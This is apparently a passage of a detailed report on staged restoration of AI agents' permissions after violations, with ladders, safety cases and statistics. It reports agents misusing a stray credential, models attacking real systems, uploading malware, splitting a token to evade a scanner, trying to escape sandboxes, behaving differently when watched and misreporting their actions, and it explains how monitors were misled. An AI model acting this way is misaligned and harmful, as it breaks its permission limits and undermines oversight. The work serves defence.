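After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing activity that triggers a security alert. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff could not have left the late-June cybersecurity test running just because they knew it had caused the alert.

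Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent with access to live systems. OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, so an agent could continue for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. The coding agent in the example needed only moments to change the customer database. Software should pause an agent like that first, and the team should use the half hour to decide whether to let it continue.

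If every alarm triggers a demotion, a monitor that raises one false alarm a month will keep an agent from ever completing a four-month restoration. The plan should therefore distinguish a pause from a demotion. During a pause, the agent stays at its current step, and if a person records that the alarm was false, it resumes there without restarting the hold period. It moves down if the violation was real or if nobody can explain the alarm.

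Cutting an agent off can also leave its work in an unknown state. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that revoking access stops future reads but does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted or recall information it has sent. If a request timed out just before the revocation, the operator may not know whether it went through. Someone has to find out before the agent, or a person finishing its work, tries the same change again.

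### A worked ladder for a coding agent

The following ladder is for the coding agent that used a stray token to change the live customer database. It assumes that engineers have removed the token from the configuration file and tried to correct the agent's behaviour. The numbers are illustrative, and the agent must meet both the time and the task requirements of each hold period.

| Step | Permissions added | Hold period | Conditions for promotion | Trigger for rollback |
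|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read copies | Read copied code and logs, without secrets or customer data; one session at a time; no network | 1 week and 60 tasks | The agent passes a re-creation of the token incident, and a reviewer finds no attempt to leave the copy | Any use of a dummy token planted in the files |
| 2. Write and test in a sandbox | Edit the copied code and run tests for up to an hour | 1 week and 100 tasks | Every changed file has a clear connection to its task | An attempt to reach a network or to change its own settings or monitoring |
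| 3. Propose real changes | Read the real code repository and submit changes for a person to accept; a new credential for that repository only | 2 weeks and 100 proposals | Reviewers find no unrelated change hidden in a proposal | Use of the credential for anything else |
| 4. Use test systems | Reach named internal services, including a test database; work for up to four hours | 2 weeks and 200 tasks | Reviewers can explain every call to another service, and the monitor catches staged violations | A call to an unlisted service, or repeated attempts after a refusal |
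| 5. Change live systems with approval | Read live systems; make a change once a person has approved that exact change | 4 weeks and 100 approved changes | Every live change matches its approval | A live change with no matching approval |
| 6. Work unsupervised | Reach listed internet sites; make routine, reversible live changes without asking; work overnight; run up to five copies | 8 weeks and 1,000 tasks | A review of the whole record supports full service | Any violation, or contact with an unlisted site or agent |

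Every trigger immediately pauses the agent. If the agent has used the dummy token or interfered with its monitoring, it goes back to isolation. After a lesser violation, it goes back one step, unless the investigation finds something worse. The agent may not delete live data at any step, including full service.

The order keeps the agent away from the place where it failed until it has worked elsewhere. The agent gets no credential until step 3 and cannot touch the live database until step 5. Longer sessions and extra copies come late because they multiply the effects of any remaining fault. Step 6 adds several permissions at once, so a cautious operator would split it, since otherwise the operator may not know which permissions contributed to a failure.

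Starting with read-only access also helps the operator find out how much access the job needs. Zhou and Zhang suggest first authorising limited exploration, in which the agent looks for a plan that works within its existing permissions, and then deciding separately on any request for more. The coding agent may need only the test database for most billing repairs.

The full restoration takes at least 18 weeks, although the agent starts proposing real changes after two. By the end of step 4 it has completed 460 tasks, roughly the number of clean tasks required after a single violation in the earlier calculation. Tasks from the earliest steps are weaker evidence of good behavior, however, because an agent with only a sealed copy has few ways to overstep.

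*Soei* (2026), a proposed system for recording evidence about the work of coding agents, has a similar ladder of five levels. At the lowest the agent only suggests code, and at the highest it merges and deploys code within a set policy. Each level has its own evidence requirements, and an agent has a separate level for each class of task, so it could publish documentation by itself while only suggesting changes to billing code. The operator in the example could also set levels by class of task. But *Soei*'s levels mostly describe how much of the agent's work a person checks. A restoration ladder must also control what the agent can reach, because in the example the harm came through a credential.

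### What makes a gate hold

A gate fails if the agent can get the same permission another way, or if an approval covers more than the reviewer meant. Each approval should therefore cover one exact change, specified as a particular version of the agent with a particular list of permissions in a particular environment. If engineers replace the model, the approval lapses. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, each grant lists the kinds of change to the agent that don't invalidate it. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent's permissions are still under the permission ceiling.

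An approval may also need to lapse when the agent itself is the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that its operator tested and approved for normal market conditions. A severe market disruption undermines that approval, even though the agent's model and credentials have not changed. For the coding agent, a new database with different access rules could have a similar effect.

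The restrictions in an approval can be lost when a system turns it into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice, and the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service would then deliver the summary to Bob, even though it checks the credential correctly. The same problem could arise at step 3 of the ladder if the code service offers only a token that opens every repository in the company. The operator would then have to put another check in front of the service or delay the step.

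Grants should expire unless somebody renews them, so that a forgotten grant ends by itself. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, observes that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that checks agents' actions before they happen, goes further and refuses any action without a valid decision record. When a waiting action is approved, the software also checks it again under the current rules, in case they have changed.

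Checks at the moment of action matter because agents often queue work for later. In another of Shajari's examples, a trading order is approved and queued, but new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. The order was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42, so the final checkpoint rejects it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested this idea with 112 operations that relied on outdated authority. A system that checked permission only at the start stopped none of them, while one that rechecked before each sensitive operation stopped all 112. The rechecking system also let legitimate recovery work finish in all 32 trials. These were small local tests in which a script chose the actions, so they show that the mechanism works, but not how well it works against an agent looking for a way past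 it.

The operator should issue new credentials and never reactivate the old ones. In AWS's containment procedure, software attaches a deny-all rule to the agent's identity and keeps the identity for investigators. Deleting that rule would be the fastest way to bring the agent back, but it would restore every old permission at once. Copies of the old tokens may also remain in files that nobody has searched.

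Memory and files need checking as well. According to *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a group of delivery agents returning to an area that had been closed to them can reuse trusted knowledge of the routes but should reject approvals issued before the restriction. The coding agent could likewise keep its notes on how the billing code works, but a note telling it to look for old tokens when the database refuses a request would have to be deleted. Someone should also read any scripts it wrote before they run again. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends recording the source of each memory and keeping earlier versions to restore. Restoring an earlier version helps only if the operator knows when the trouble began.

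Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own permissions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns that an agent able to edit its own area of a cloud system could widen its access by changing a label there, so a separate platform team should control the link between the agent's identity and its permissions. Other agents can also undo a restriction accidentally. *From Emergence to Reversibility* describes a supervisor who cuts a communication relay to stop certain dispatches. A repair agent sees only a broken link and builds a replacement, which lets the forbidden dispatches resume. The paper suggests letting repair agents propose fixes, while a supervisory process that they cannot modify installs only those that keep the restriction in force.

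### Circuit breakers and nuclear hold points

Engineers have restored other systems in stages for decades. A software circuit breaker, for example, sits between a program and a service it depends on. After too many requests fail, the breaker opens and immediately rejects further requests, which gives the service time to recover. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few requests through. If they succeed, it closes and normal traffic resumes; otherwise it opens again.

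Like the bottom of the ladder, the half-open state limits the damage from a failed return, but a timer and a few successful requests are enough to restore everything. That works for an overloaded service because its faults usually show up at once and it treats a trial request like any other. An agent's fault may show up only rarely. The careless agent in the earlier calculation, which oversteps in one task out of 100, would complete ten trial tasks without overstepping about 90 per cent of the time.

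An agent may also behave differently during the trial. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated or adjusted their behaviour to suit the evaluation. These experiments took place in controlled settings, and the researchers think most present-day agents have no hidden agenda. They also warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The operator of a restoration should therefore choose which tasks count towards a hold period. The circuit breaker in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* never restores an agent automatically. It opens when an agent repeatedly fails to fix the same thing or keeps running into refusals, and then hands the incident to a person.

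Nuclear plants provide a closer model. Operators bring a new reactor up to full power in stages, often stopping at levels such as 25, 50 and 75 per cent. At each hold point they compare measurements with predictions, and power cannot rise until a designated person or body releases the hold. As on the agent's ladder, only increases need approval, and automatic systems can shut the reactor down at any time. Operators also make their predictions before they see the measurements. A reviewer can do the same by writing down, before each step, which services the agent should need and how often its requests should be refused.

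The comparison fails because engineers can use physics to predict much of a reactor's behaviour at 75 per cent power from its behaviour at 50. Network access lets an agent do new kinds of things, and a month without incidents offline is little evidence of how it will use a network. OpenAI's long-horizon model also searched for ways around its limits, which a reactor doesn't do. An agent can use what it learned at one step to get past the controls at the next, so the operator may have to retest old barriers after each promotion.

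### Fixed steps or steps set after diagnosis

An operator who fixes the steps in advance can write them calmly, before users are asking for the agent back. Had OpenAI published such steps, outsiders could have judged its August restart against them. Fixed steps also offer some protection against a wrong diagnosis. If OpenAI had been required to run only a few closely watched agents for a set period after its early-July repair, it might have found the remaining flaw before the agents reached Hugging Face. Staff can also rehearse a fixed procedure. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, and the same exercise could include restoring the agent.

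The argument for waiting is that different faults make different permissions dangerous. Weber and Taneja distinguish three reasons an agent's results might get worse, each of which calls for a different response: the agent has declined, the people it learns from have changed how they work, or the standard used to judge it has changed. Violations also call for different responses. If the coding agent had broken out of its sandbox, a ladder that began in the same sandbox would be too lenient. If several agents had planned the violation together, the ladder above would test for the problem far too late, since it allows only one copy until step 6. OpenAI's choice to set separate conditions for each workload after the break-in therefore makes sense, although it leaves more room for pressure to influence each decision.

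A workable compromise is to fix the states, the ceiling, the asymmetry and the minimum hold periods in advance, then use the diagnosis to add, reorder or lengthen steps. Any change that makes the ladder easier should need the same approval as a promotion. For the coding agent, this would probably mean adding a test before step 3 in which the agent finds a working credential it has no permission to use. If investigators conclude that the stray token was the only problem, an authorised person could let the agent start at step 3, but should have to record why the first two steps are unnecessary.

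## What evidence should a reviewer require before each step?

The most useful evidence for taking or skipping a step is a confirmed explanation of why the agent misbehaved, because it helps predict what the agent will do in untested situations. A repair aimed at that cause is the next most useful, followed by reruns of the original situation, tests built from past failures, and attempts to break out of the agent's environment. A clean record at the current step is the weakest evidence, though the easiest to collect. This ranking is rough, since a careful test can be more useful than a careless explanation, and operators often have no explanation.

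### Cause and repair

Investigators can test an explanation of an incident by changing the suspected cause in the record and rerunning the agent from that point. Anthropic did this after its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have been offline. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with nearly the same name.

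The researchers first added a registration record for a business several years old, to make it clearer that the company was real. The share of reruns in which the model acted against the company's site barely changed, from about 69 per cent to 67. When they then added a notice on the site that access was not permitted, the share fell to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model did no more than read. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the share to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real.

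Investigators could treat the stray token the same way, labeling it as another team's in some reruns and marking the database as live in others. If only the label stops it, the agent probably treats any working credential as permission, and the reviewer should worry about every other credential it might find.

Reruns like these identify what in the situation set off the action. They don't show why training produced a model that would act that way, which is much harder to find out. Anthropic looked for the root cause of the incident that worried it most and found no single cause. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

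Anthropic's first explanation was also wrong, or at least too lenient on the models. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Researchers later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. This supported Anthropic's view, reached by late August, that its models had explained away such signs. A reviewer who had accepted the July explanation would have asked for a better-configured test environment but no changes to the model.

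A repair is convincing if the failure returns when engineers remove the repair. It also has to work under the conditions of the job. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, at points close to its harmful actions, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since the reminder. An engineer who repaired the coding agent by adding "use only the credentials we gave you" to the start of each task might see excellent results in short tests and much worse ones after four hours of work. The comparison isn't exact, because Mythos 5 was already well into an attack when the reruns began.

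### Replaying the original situation

Before OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model, it tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, meaning actions that went against what its users or the company wanted. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

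OpenAI described three of the misses. In one, the model started a second coding agent to reach a command-line tool, using a "yolo" setting that the job did not require. In another, it found that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines running under its owner's name. It also tried, without a good reason, to get into other employees' machines, but failed. In the third, its commands were hanging, so it issued one that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

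The last two seem more serious than "low-severity" suggests. The processes survived only because the command failed, and trying to enter colleagues' machines is similar to what the coding agent did with its token. A reviewer should grade a miss by what the agent attempted and what the same attempt could do with the next step's permissions. The replay was also better evidence about the safeguards than about the model, because the safeguards could catch misaligned actions only if the model was still attempting them.

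OpenAI did not publish how many environments it replayed, how many times it ran each one, what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards caught before and after the changes, or how often the safeguards interrupted harmless work. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 10 per cent to 40 or from 60 to 95, and these would justify quite different amounts of access.

The company notes in a footnote that a replay may not lead to the same misaligned action, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. Anthropic's results suggest how much chance can matter. One of its research models broke into outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it, which looks like good judgement. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns.

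The operator therefore needs to replay the incident many times with the repair and many times without it. Suppose the unrepaired coding agent uses the stray token in one replay out of 20. Even if the repair did nothing, the agent would get through ten replays in a row without using the token about 60 per cent of the time.

A monitor is easier to test, because investigators can run it on a fixed record of the incident. Anthropic tried this with several monitors, and the results depended heavily on the incident. The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor, like the model, to treat the events as unreal. When researchers hid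 the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

A recording can't show what the agent would have done after a block. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks with similar actions, and the classifier blocked those as well.

### Tests built from past failures

An incident-derived evaluation is a test based on a real failure, usually with the details changed, that engineers can run on any later version of the agent. OpenAI reports that better results on the tests it built from the long-horizon model's violations led to safer behaviour in actual use, though it gives no figures.

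Ordinary testing can miss a failure completely. Anthropic states that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added three kinds of scenario to its standard pre-release tests: a misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution is out of scope, tasks that a model cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, and a scenario that imitates parts of the attack on Hugging Face.

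In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute numbers, because another AI system runs the exercise and tries to provoke misconduct.

The differences between the tests are more informative. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59 per cent of runs of the sandbox scenario. Mythos 5.1 never tried, yet it still did serious harm in a third of the hacking exercises. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, including Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems a few months earlier. A reviewer with only that test would have passed Mythos 5. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did carry out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, so the test can detect that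 particular failure, but not necessarily others.

The same difficulty affects any test that guided the repair. Engineers adjust the agent until it passes, so a pass is almost certain by the time the reviewer sees the result. Passing shows that they have fixed the old failure, but not that the agent has no others, or even that it has learned anything more general than how to pass this one test.

A reviewer should require results from tests based on incidents that were kept from the people training and tuning the agent. These tests should run only after the repair is finished. If the agent passes them too, the repair works on more than the cases used to develop it. Each test works properly only once, because when engineers use a failure to improve the agent, that test has also guided the repair.

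Holding back an incident to test the repair leaves much less material for the repair itself when incidents are few, as they usually are. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incident as serious as the four it already knew about. Holding back one of those four would have removed a quarter of the repair material and given the reviewer only one extra test. All four came from exercises by the same outside partner, so the held-back incident might have been too similar to the others to reveal much.

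An approach that takes less work is to hold back a test of the underlying tendency. Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios that tempt a model into biased reasoning, such as explaining away a clear prohibition, and ran each one five times per model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and the two newer models a little under 2. Anthropic did not track biased reasoning closely while training these models, so it probably had not tuned them to this test. The comparison may still make the newer models look better than they are, because the researchers picked scenarios that brought out the fault in Mythos 5 and other models.

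The software company has only one incident and can't hold it back as a test. It can ask a second team to write variations that the repairing engineers never see, such as a colleague's open session or a password in an old chat log. It can also borrow incidents from other companies. For example, OpenAI's account of its model splitting a login token in two would make a good test for any coding agent.

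### Attacking the environment

Even with evidence about the agent's behaviour, the operator has to attack the agent's sandbox, network limits and credentials to find out what happens if the agent misbehaves anyway. Anthropic asks outside testers to make supervised escape attempts. It recommends having the model study the sandbox's configuration first, and then working without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now continuously runs the escape tests it ran during its September pause.

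Engineers can close any route that a successful attack reveals, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker found nothing in the time it had. The attacker should therefore be at least as capable as the agent awaiting restoration, and the result goes out of date whenever engineers change the environment or a stronger model arrives. Even a perfect result would be evidence only about the barrier, not about whether the agent would test it, which matters more as later steps remove barriers.

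The test should include the agent's shutdown mechanism. OpenAI reports that a central control can now halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. The software company could similarly measure how long it takes to stop its agent during a real task.

### Clean conduct, and models that recognise a test

A clean record at the current step is useful because it comes from real work, but it covers only the permissions the agent already has, and a rare fault can take a very long time to appear. The agent may also recognise the situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

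In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, every run with a severely harmful action involved a model that had concluded the situation was at least partly fake. This is close to the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is checking. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it wrote that the systems were real but the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models reached such conclusions less often and were less likely to do harm when they did.

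These models were right that the exercises were simulations, so Anthropic can't be sure they would act the same way on the real internet. But the summer's incidents began when models mistook the real internet for part of an exercise. A model's conduct in an apparent test, good or bad, therefore doesn't reliably predict its conduct in real work.

Mythos 5 also answered differently depending on who it expected to read the answer. When researchers asked whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers, compared with 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic calls the effect small, but it is still a reason for a reviewer to give less weight to answers and conduct that the agent expects someone to inspect.

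According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds above which work cannot proceed. The simplest method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that finds only what the model writes down. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity detected signs of "this is real" in 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated. Those tools can produce false readings, so the figure is weak evidence at most.

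An agent in the early steps of restoration has many clues that it is being tested, such as copied data, no network access, and an access token left in an easy-to-find file. If the agent remarked on signs of a test during a task, the reviewer should not count its good behavior on that task as evidence, and should give more weight to unannounced checks placed within ordinary work.

### The agent's own account

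Asking the agent what it did is quick and sometimes very useful. OpenAI's long-horizon model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it had split the login token to get past the scanner. Without that explanation, investigators would have had to work out the purpose of the odd-looking code themselves.

The agent's own account is poor proof, because its answers change with the question. Opus 4.7 claimed in 75 per cent of its answers that it had authorisation to test the real company's system. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that it had no authorisation. Another Anthropic model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated.

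Some models also misreport their work in ordinary use. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not always tell users honestly which actions it had taken.

Investigators should treat each answer as a lead and check it against logs the agent cannot edit. If the coding agent reports that it found the token in a configuration file and saw two others nearby, investigators can look for the other two, but they cannot check a promise that it will never do this again. They should check confessions as carefully as denials, because a leading question can produce a false confession.

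### A safety case for one step

The reviewer has several kinds of evidence, each with a gap, and must judge whether together they justify a particular step. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often set out such a judgement as a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case states the scope in which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

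Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument from inability for present-day models, in which a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. An operator can't use that argument for an agent that has already changed a live database. The operator has to show that the agent won't repeat the violation, or that the safeguards will hold if it tries.

The outline below is for step 3 of the coding agent's restoration, when the agent first gets a credential and may propose changes to the real code. The scope is one version of the agent, working in a single session of up to an hour, with one new credential for one repository. The objective is that the agent uses no other credential and that no change takes effect until a person accepts it.

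| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators know what set off the violation | Reruns in which a label on the token changes the agent's behaviour | Why training left the agent with this tendency |
| The repaired agent leaves other credentials alone | Repeated replays with and without the repair, plus variations the engineers never saw | Only one real incident to build on |
| The agent could do little harm if it tried | Failed attacks on the sandbox, and proof that the credential opens nothing else | Routes the attackers missed |
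| Staff would notice and stop it | Staged violations and a timed shutdown | Violations unlike the staged ones |
| Its conduct so far fits the other claims | 100 clean tasks at step 2 | Few chances to overstep, and possible awareness of a test |

The argument is stronger when the claims could not all fail for the same reason. If the second claim is false, the third can still protect the database, because a sandbox doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. The fourth claim is less independent than it looks if the monitor relies on the agent's written reasoning. In the Mythos 5 incident, the bad reasoning that accompanied the attack also misled the monitor. Such arguments rely so heavily on monitoring that OpenAI has proposed making it the first thing developers must demonstrate before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve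 human control* (2026).

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases for its own restarts. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that by 9 September OpenAI had made an alignment evaluation compulsory before wider internal use of Astra. On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

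*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says the proposal would require someone from another team to look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report that the training team must answer. The developer would also need a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the safety case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate it. A plan like this would suit any restoration, since a safety case for step 3 no longer holds once someone finds another token in the repository.

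The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the long-horizon model, which staff were using for ordinary work. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI resumed training three days after the September proposal. Outsiders would learn a good deal from the safety case for that restart if the company published it.

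Critics of safety cases in other industries object that these can create false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the related concern that people asked to argue for safety will reason towards the answer they want. A team with forty unfinished tasks waiting would be strongly tempted to do this. The dissent report is a sensible defence, as long as its author doesn't also need the agent back.

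The same discussion quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects safety cases to help mainly by making researchers think more clearly. He argues that one problem safety cases highlight is a fault too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to appear in use. Better documentation won't reveal such a fault at step 3, so the operator can only limit the damage the agent could do before the fault appears.

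## How large should each step be, and how long should it last?

The size of a step is the amount of harm the agent could do before somebody next reviews it. It depends on how many actions the agent will take at that step and the worst harm each action could do. A coding agent that edits a sealed copy of the billing code 1,000 times takes a smaller step than one that makes ten changes to the live customer database.

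An operator can compare violations at different steps by how long the damage would take to repair. Suppose the software company will risk about 30 hours of repair work at any one step. If an unauthorised edit in the sandbox takes an hour to undo, the company can tolerate 30 of them. If an unauthorised change to the live database could take 100 hours to repair, the company can tolerate an average of only 0.3 such changes, which means accepting roughly a one-in-four chance of a violation. The 100 hours should be the repair time for the worst plausible change, since most bad changes to a database do little damage but one could wipe out the customer records.

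A hold period measured only in weeks doesn't limit exposure, because an agent might finish ten tasks or ten thousand in a week. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists other limits for a trial period: the share of requests the agent handles, the users it serves, the tools it has, how often it may call them, the data it may use, its running time and its computing budget. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent a budget for tool calls, for changes within a period and for spending. If software stops the agent when a budget runs out, the agent can't exceed the exposure the reviewer approved.

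### Which permissions should come back first?

Reversible permissions should usually come first, because the operator can tolerate more mistakes with them and so collect evidence sooner. Reversibility depends on the environment as well as the action. The scheme in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets an agent change development systems freely, requires notification when it changes a staging copy of the live systems, and requires approval for changes to the live systems themselves. It also requires approval for deletion, even in development.

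Some permissions are harder to reverse than they look. A company can't take back leaked customer data, even if the agent only had permission to read it. Read access to real customer data may therefore belong later in a restoration than write access to a sandbox.

Returning one permission at a time makes a fault easier to trace. If the operator restores network access and a new credential on the same day, and the agent then logs in to another team's server, the operator can't tell from the timing which of the two allowed the login. If all eight permissions listed at the start came back together, any of 255 combinations could in principle be responsible.

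Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent can leak customer data, for example, only if it can both read the data and send it over a network. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, found this problem in their own product, a gate that checks each command an agent issues. They tried three cases in which an agent downloads a file, marks it as a program and then runs it. The gate recognised none of them as running code from the internet, because no single command did that. In a separate trial, an agent split an installation in a similar way without being prompted. When the usual one-line command failed, it downloaded the file separately and read it.

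The operator should judge a step by everything the agent will be able to do afterwards, not only by the permission being added. Network access is a much larger step for an agent that already reads customer data than for one that has only test files. Restoring permissions one at a time still helps, because a fault that needs two permissions can't appear until the agent has both. But the tests before the second permission is restored have to run with the earlier permissions switched on, or they will miss the fault.

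### How much longer can the next step be?

Suppose that every action has the same unknown probability $p$ of being a violation, and that the actions are independent. The chance of $n$ actions in a row without a violation is then $(1-p)^n$. A clean record is compatible with many values of $p$, but if $p$ is high, such a record would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that would produce the record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest remaining value, called the 95 per cent upper limit, is the solution of

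$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 300 clean actions, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1 per cent. If the operator then approves a step of 3,000 actions, that step could still include about 30 violations.

Taneja and Weber use the exact version of this formula to criticise a common rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals leave an upper limit of 25.9 per cent. This isn't the chance that the eleventh action will fail, which is about 8 per cent for somebody who started out considering every failure rate equally likely. On the same assumption, the 3,000 actions would bring about ten violations on average, not 30. An operator who plans for 30 is being deliberately pessimistic, which is reasonable for an agent that has already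 gone wrong once. (Taneja and Weber admit that their company's product still uses ten approvals for every kind of action that it ever lets an agent take alone.)

The limit can be turned into a rule for the length of the next step. If the operator will tolerate at most $B$ expected violations, and the next step has $m$ actions, then $m \times 3/n$ must not exceed $B$. This gives

$$m \le \frac{nB}{3}, \qquad n + m \le n\left(1 + \frac{B}{3}\right).$$

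So each step can multiply the agent's total experience by up to $1 + B/3$. The table applies this limit to an agent that has 300 clean actions and whose operator wants it to reach 30,000.

| Violations tolerated per step ($B$) | Length of the first step | Growth in total experience per step | Steps needed to reach 30,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 actions | 11 times | 2 |
| 3 | 300 actions | 2 times | 7 |
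| 0.3 | 30 actions | 1.1 times | 49 |
| 0.03 | 3 actions | 1.01 times | 463 |

Each step ends in a review, and a lower tolerance means more steps. Lowering the tolerance from three violations to 0.3 takes seven times as many reviews, and below that, halving it nearly doubles the number. The work of doing these reviews puts a practical lower limit on the tolerance, $B$. The reviews are also very unevenly spaced. At $B = 0.3$, about half of the 49 reviews take place before the agent has completed 3,000 actions, while the last few are more than 2,000 actions apart.

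The tolerance depends on the harm, so the same company can use several rows of the table. With its limit of 30 hours of repair work, it could bring the agent to 30,000 sandbox edits in two steps but would need 49 steps to reach the same number of live database changes. If the worst result can't be repaired at all, no clean record is long enough. Taneja and Weber sort agents' actions into 33 classes and never let an agent perform 13 of them unsupervised, including reading credentials and deleting code repositories.

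A similar rule for self-driving vehicles limits the probability of having any accident rather than the expected number of accidents. In an example from *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), the developer is 80 per cent confident, before driving begins, that the vehicle's accident rate is extremely low. If the developer wants 90 per cent confidence that the next period will pass without an accident, that period can contain three times as much driving as has been done so far. One test vehicle can run for a month, then three for the next month, and then nine for the month after. The fleet has then completed 13 vehicle-months, so the nine vehicles may run for another 4.3 months.

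That is much faster than the doubling at $B = 3$, because of the developer's initial confidence. By the same method, a developer who was initially only 26 per cent confident that the vehicle has no dangerous fault could extend the driving by just a fifth at a time. An agent coming out of isolation is closer to this second case, because the violation has removed most of its operator's confidence. In the method of Bishop and colleagues, a single accident completely undermines the case for continuing.

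### Why the true limit is usually higher

The best an operator can claim from a clean record alone is $3/n$. This figure depends on assumptions that a real restoration will often violate, and nearly all such violations make the agent look safer than it is.

Actions within a task are rarely independent. If the 300 clean actions came from 30 tasks of ten actions each, and the agent either respects its limits throughout a task or doesn't, the operator has only 30 independent observations. The upper limit is then about 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent. This is a good reason to count tasks, or even separate working days, when setting a hold period.

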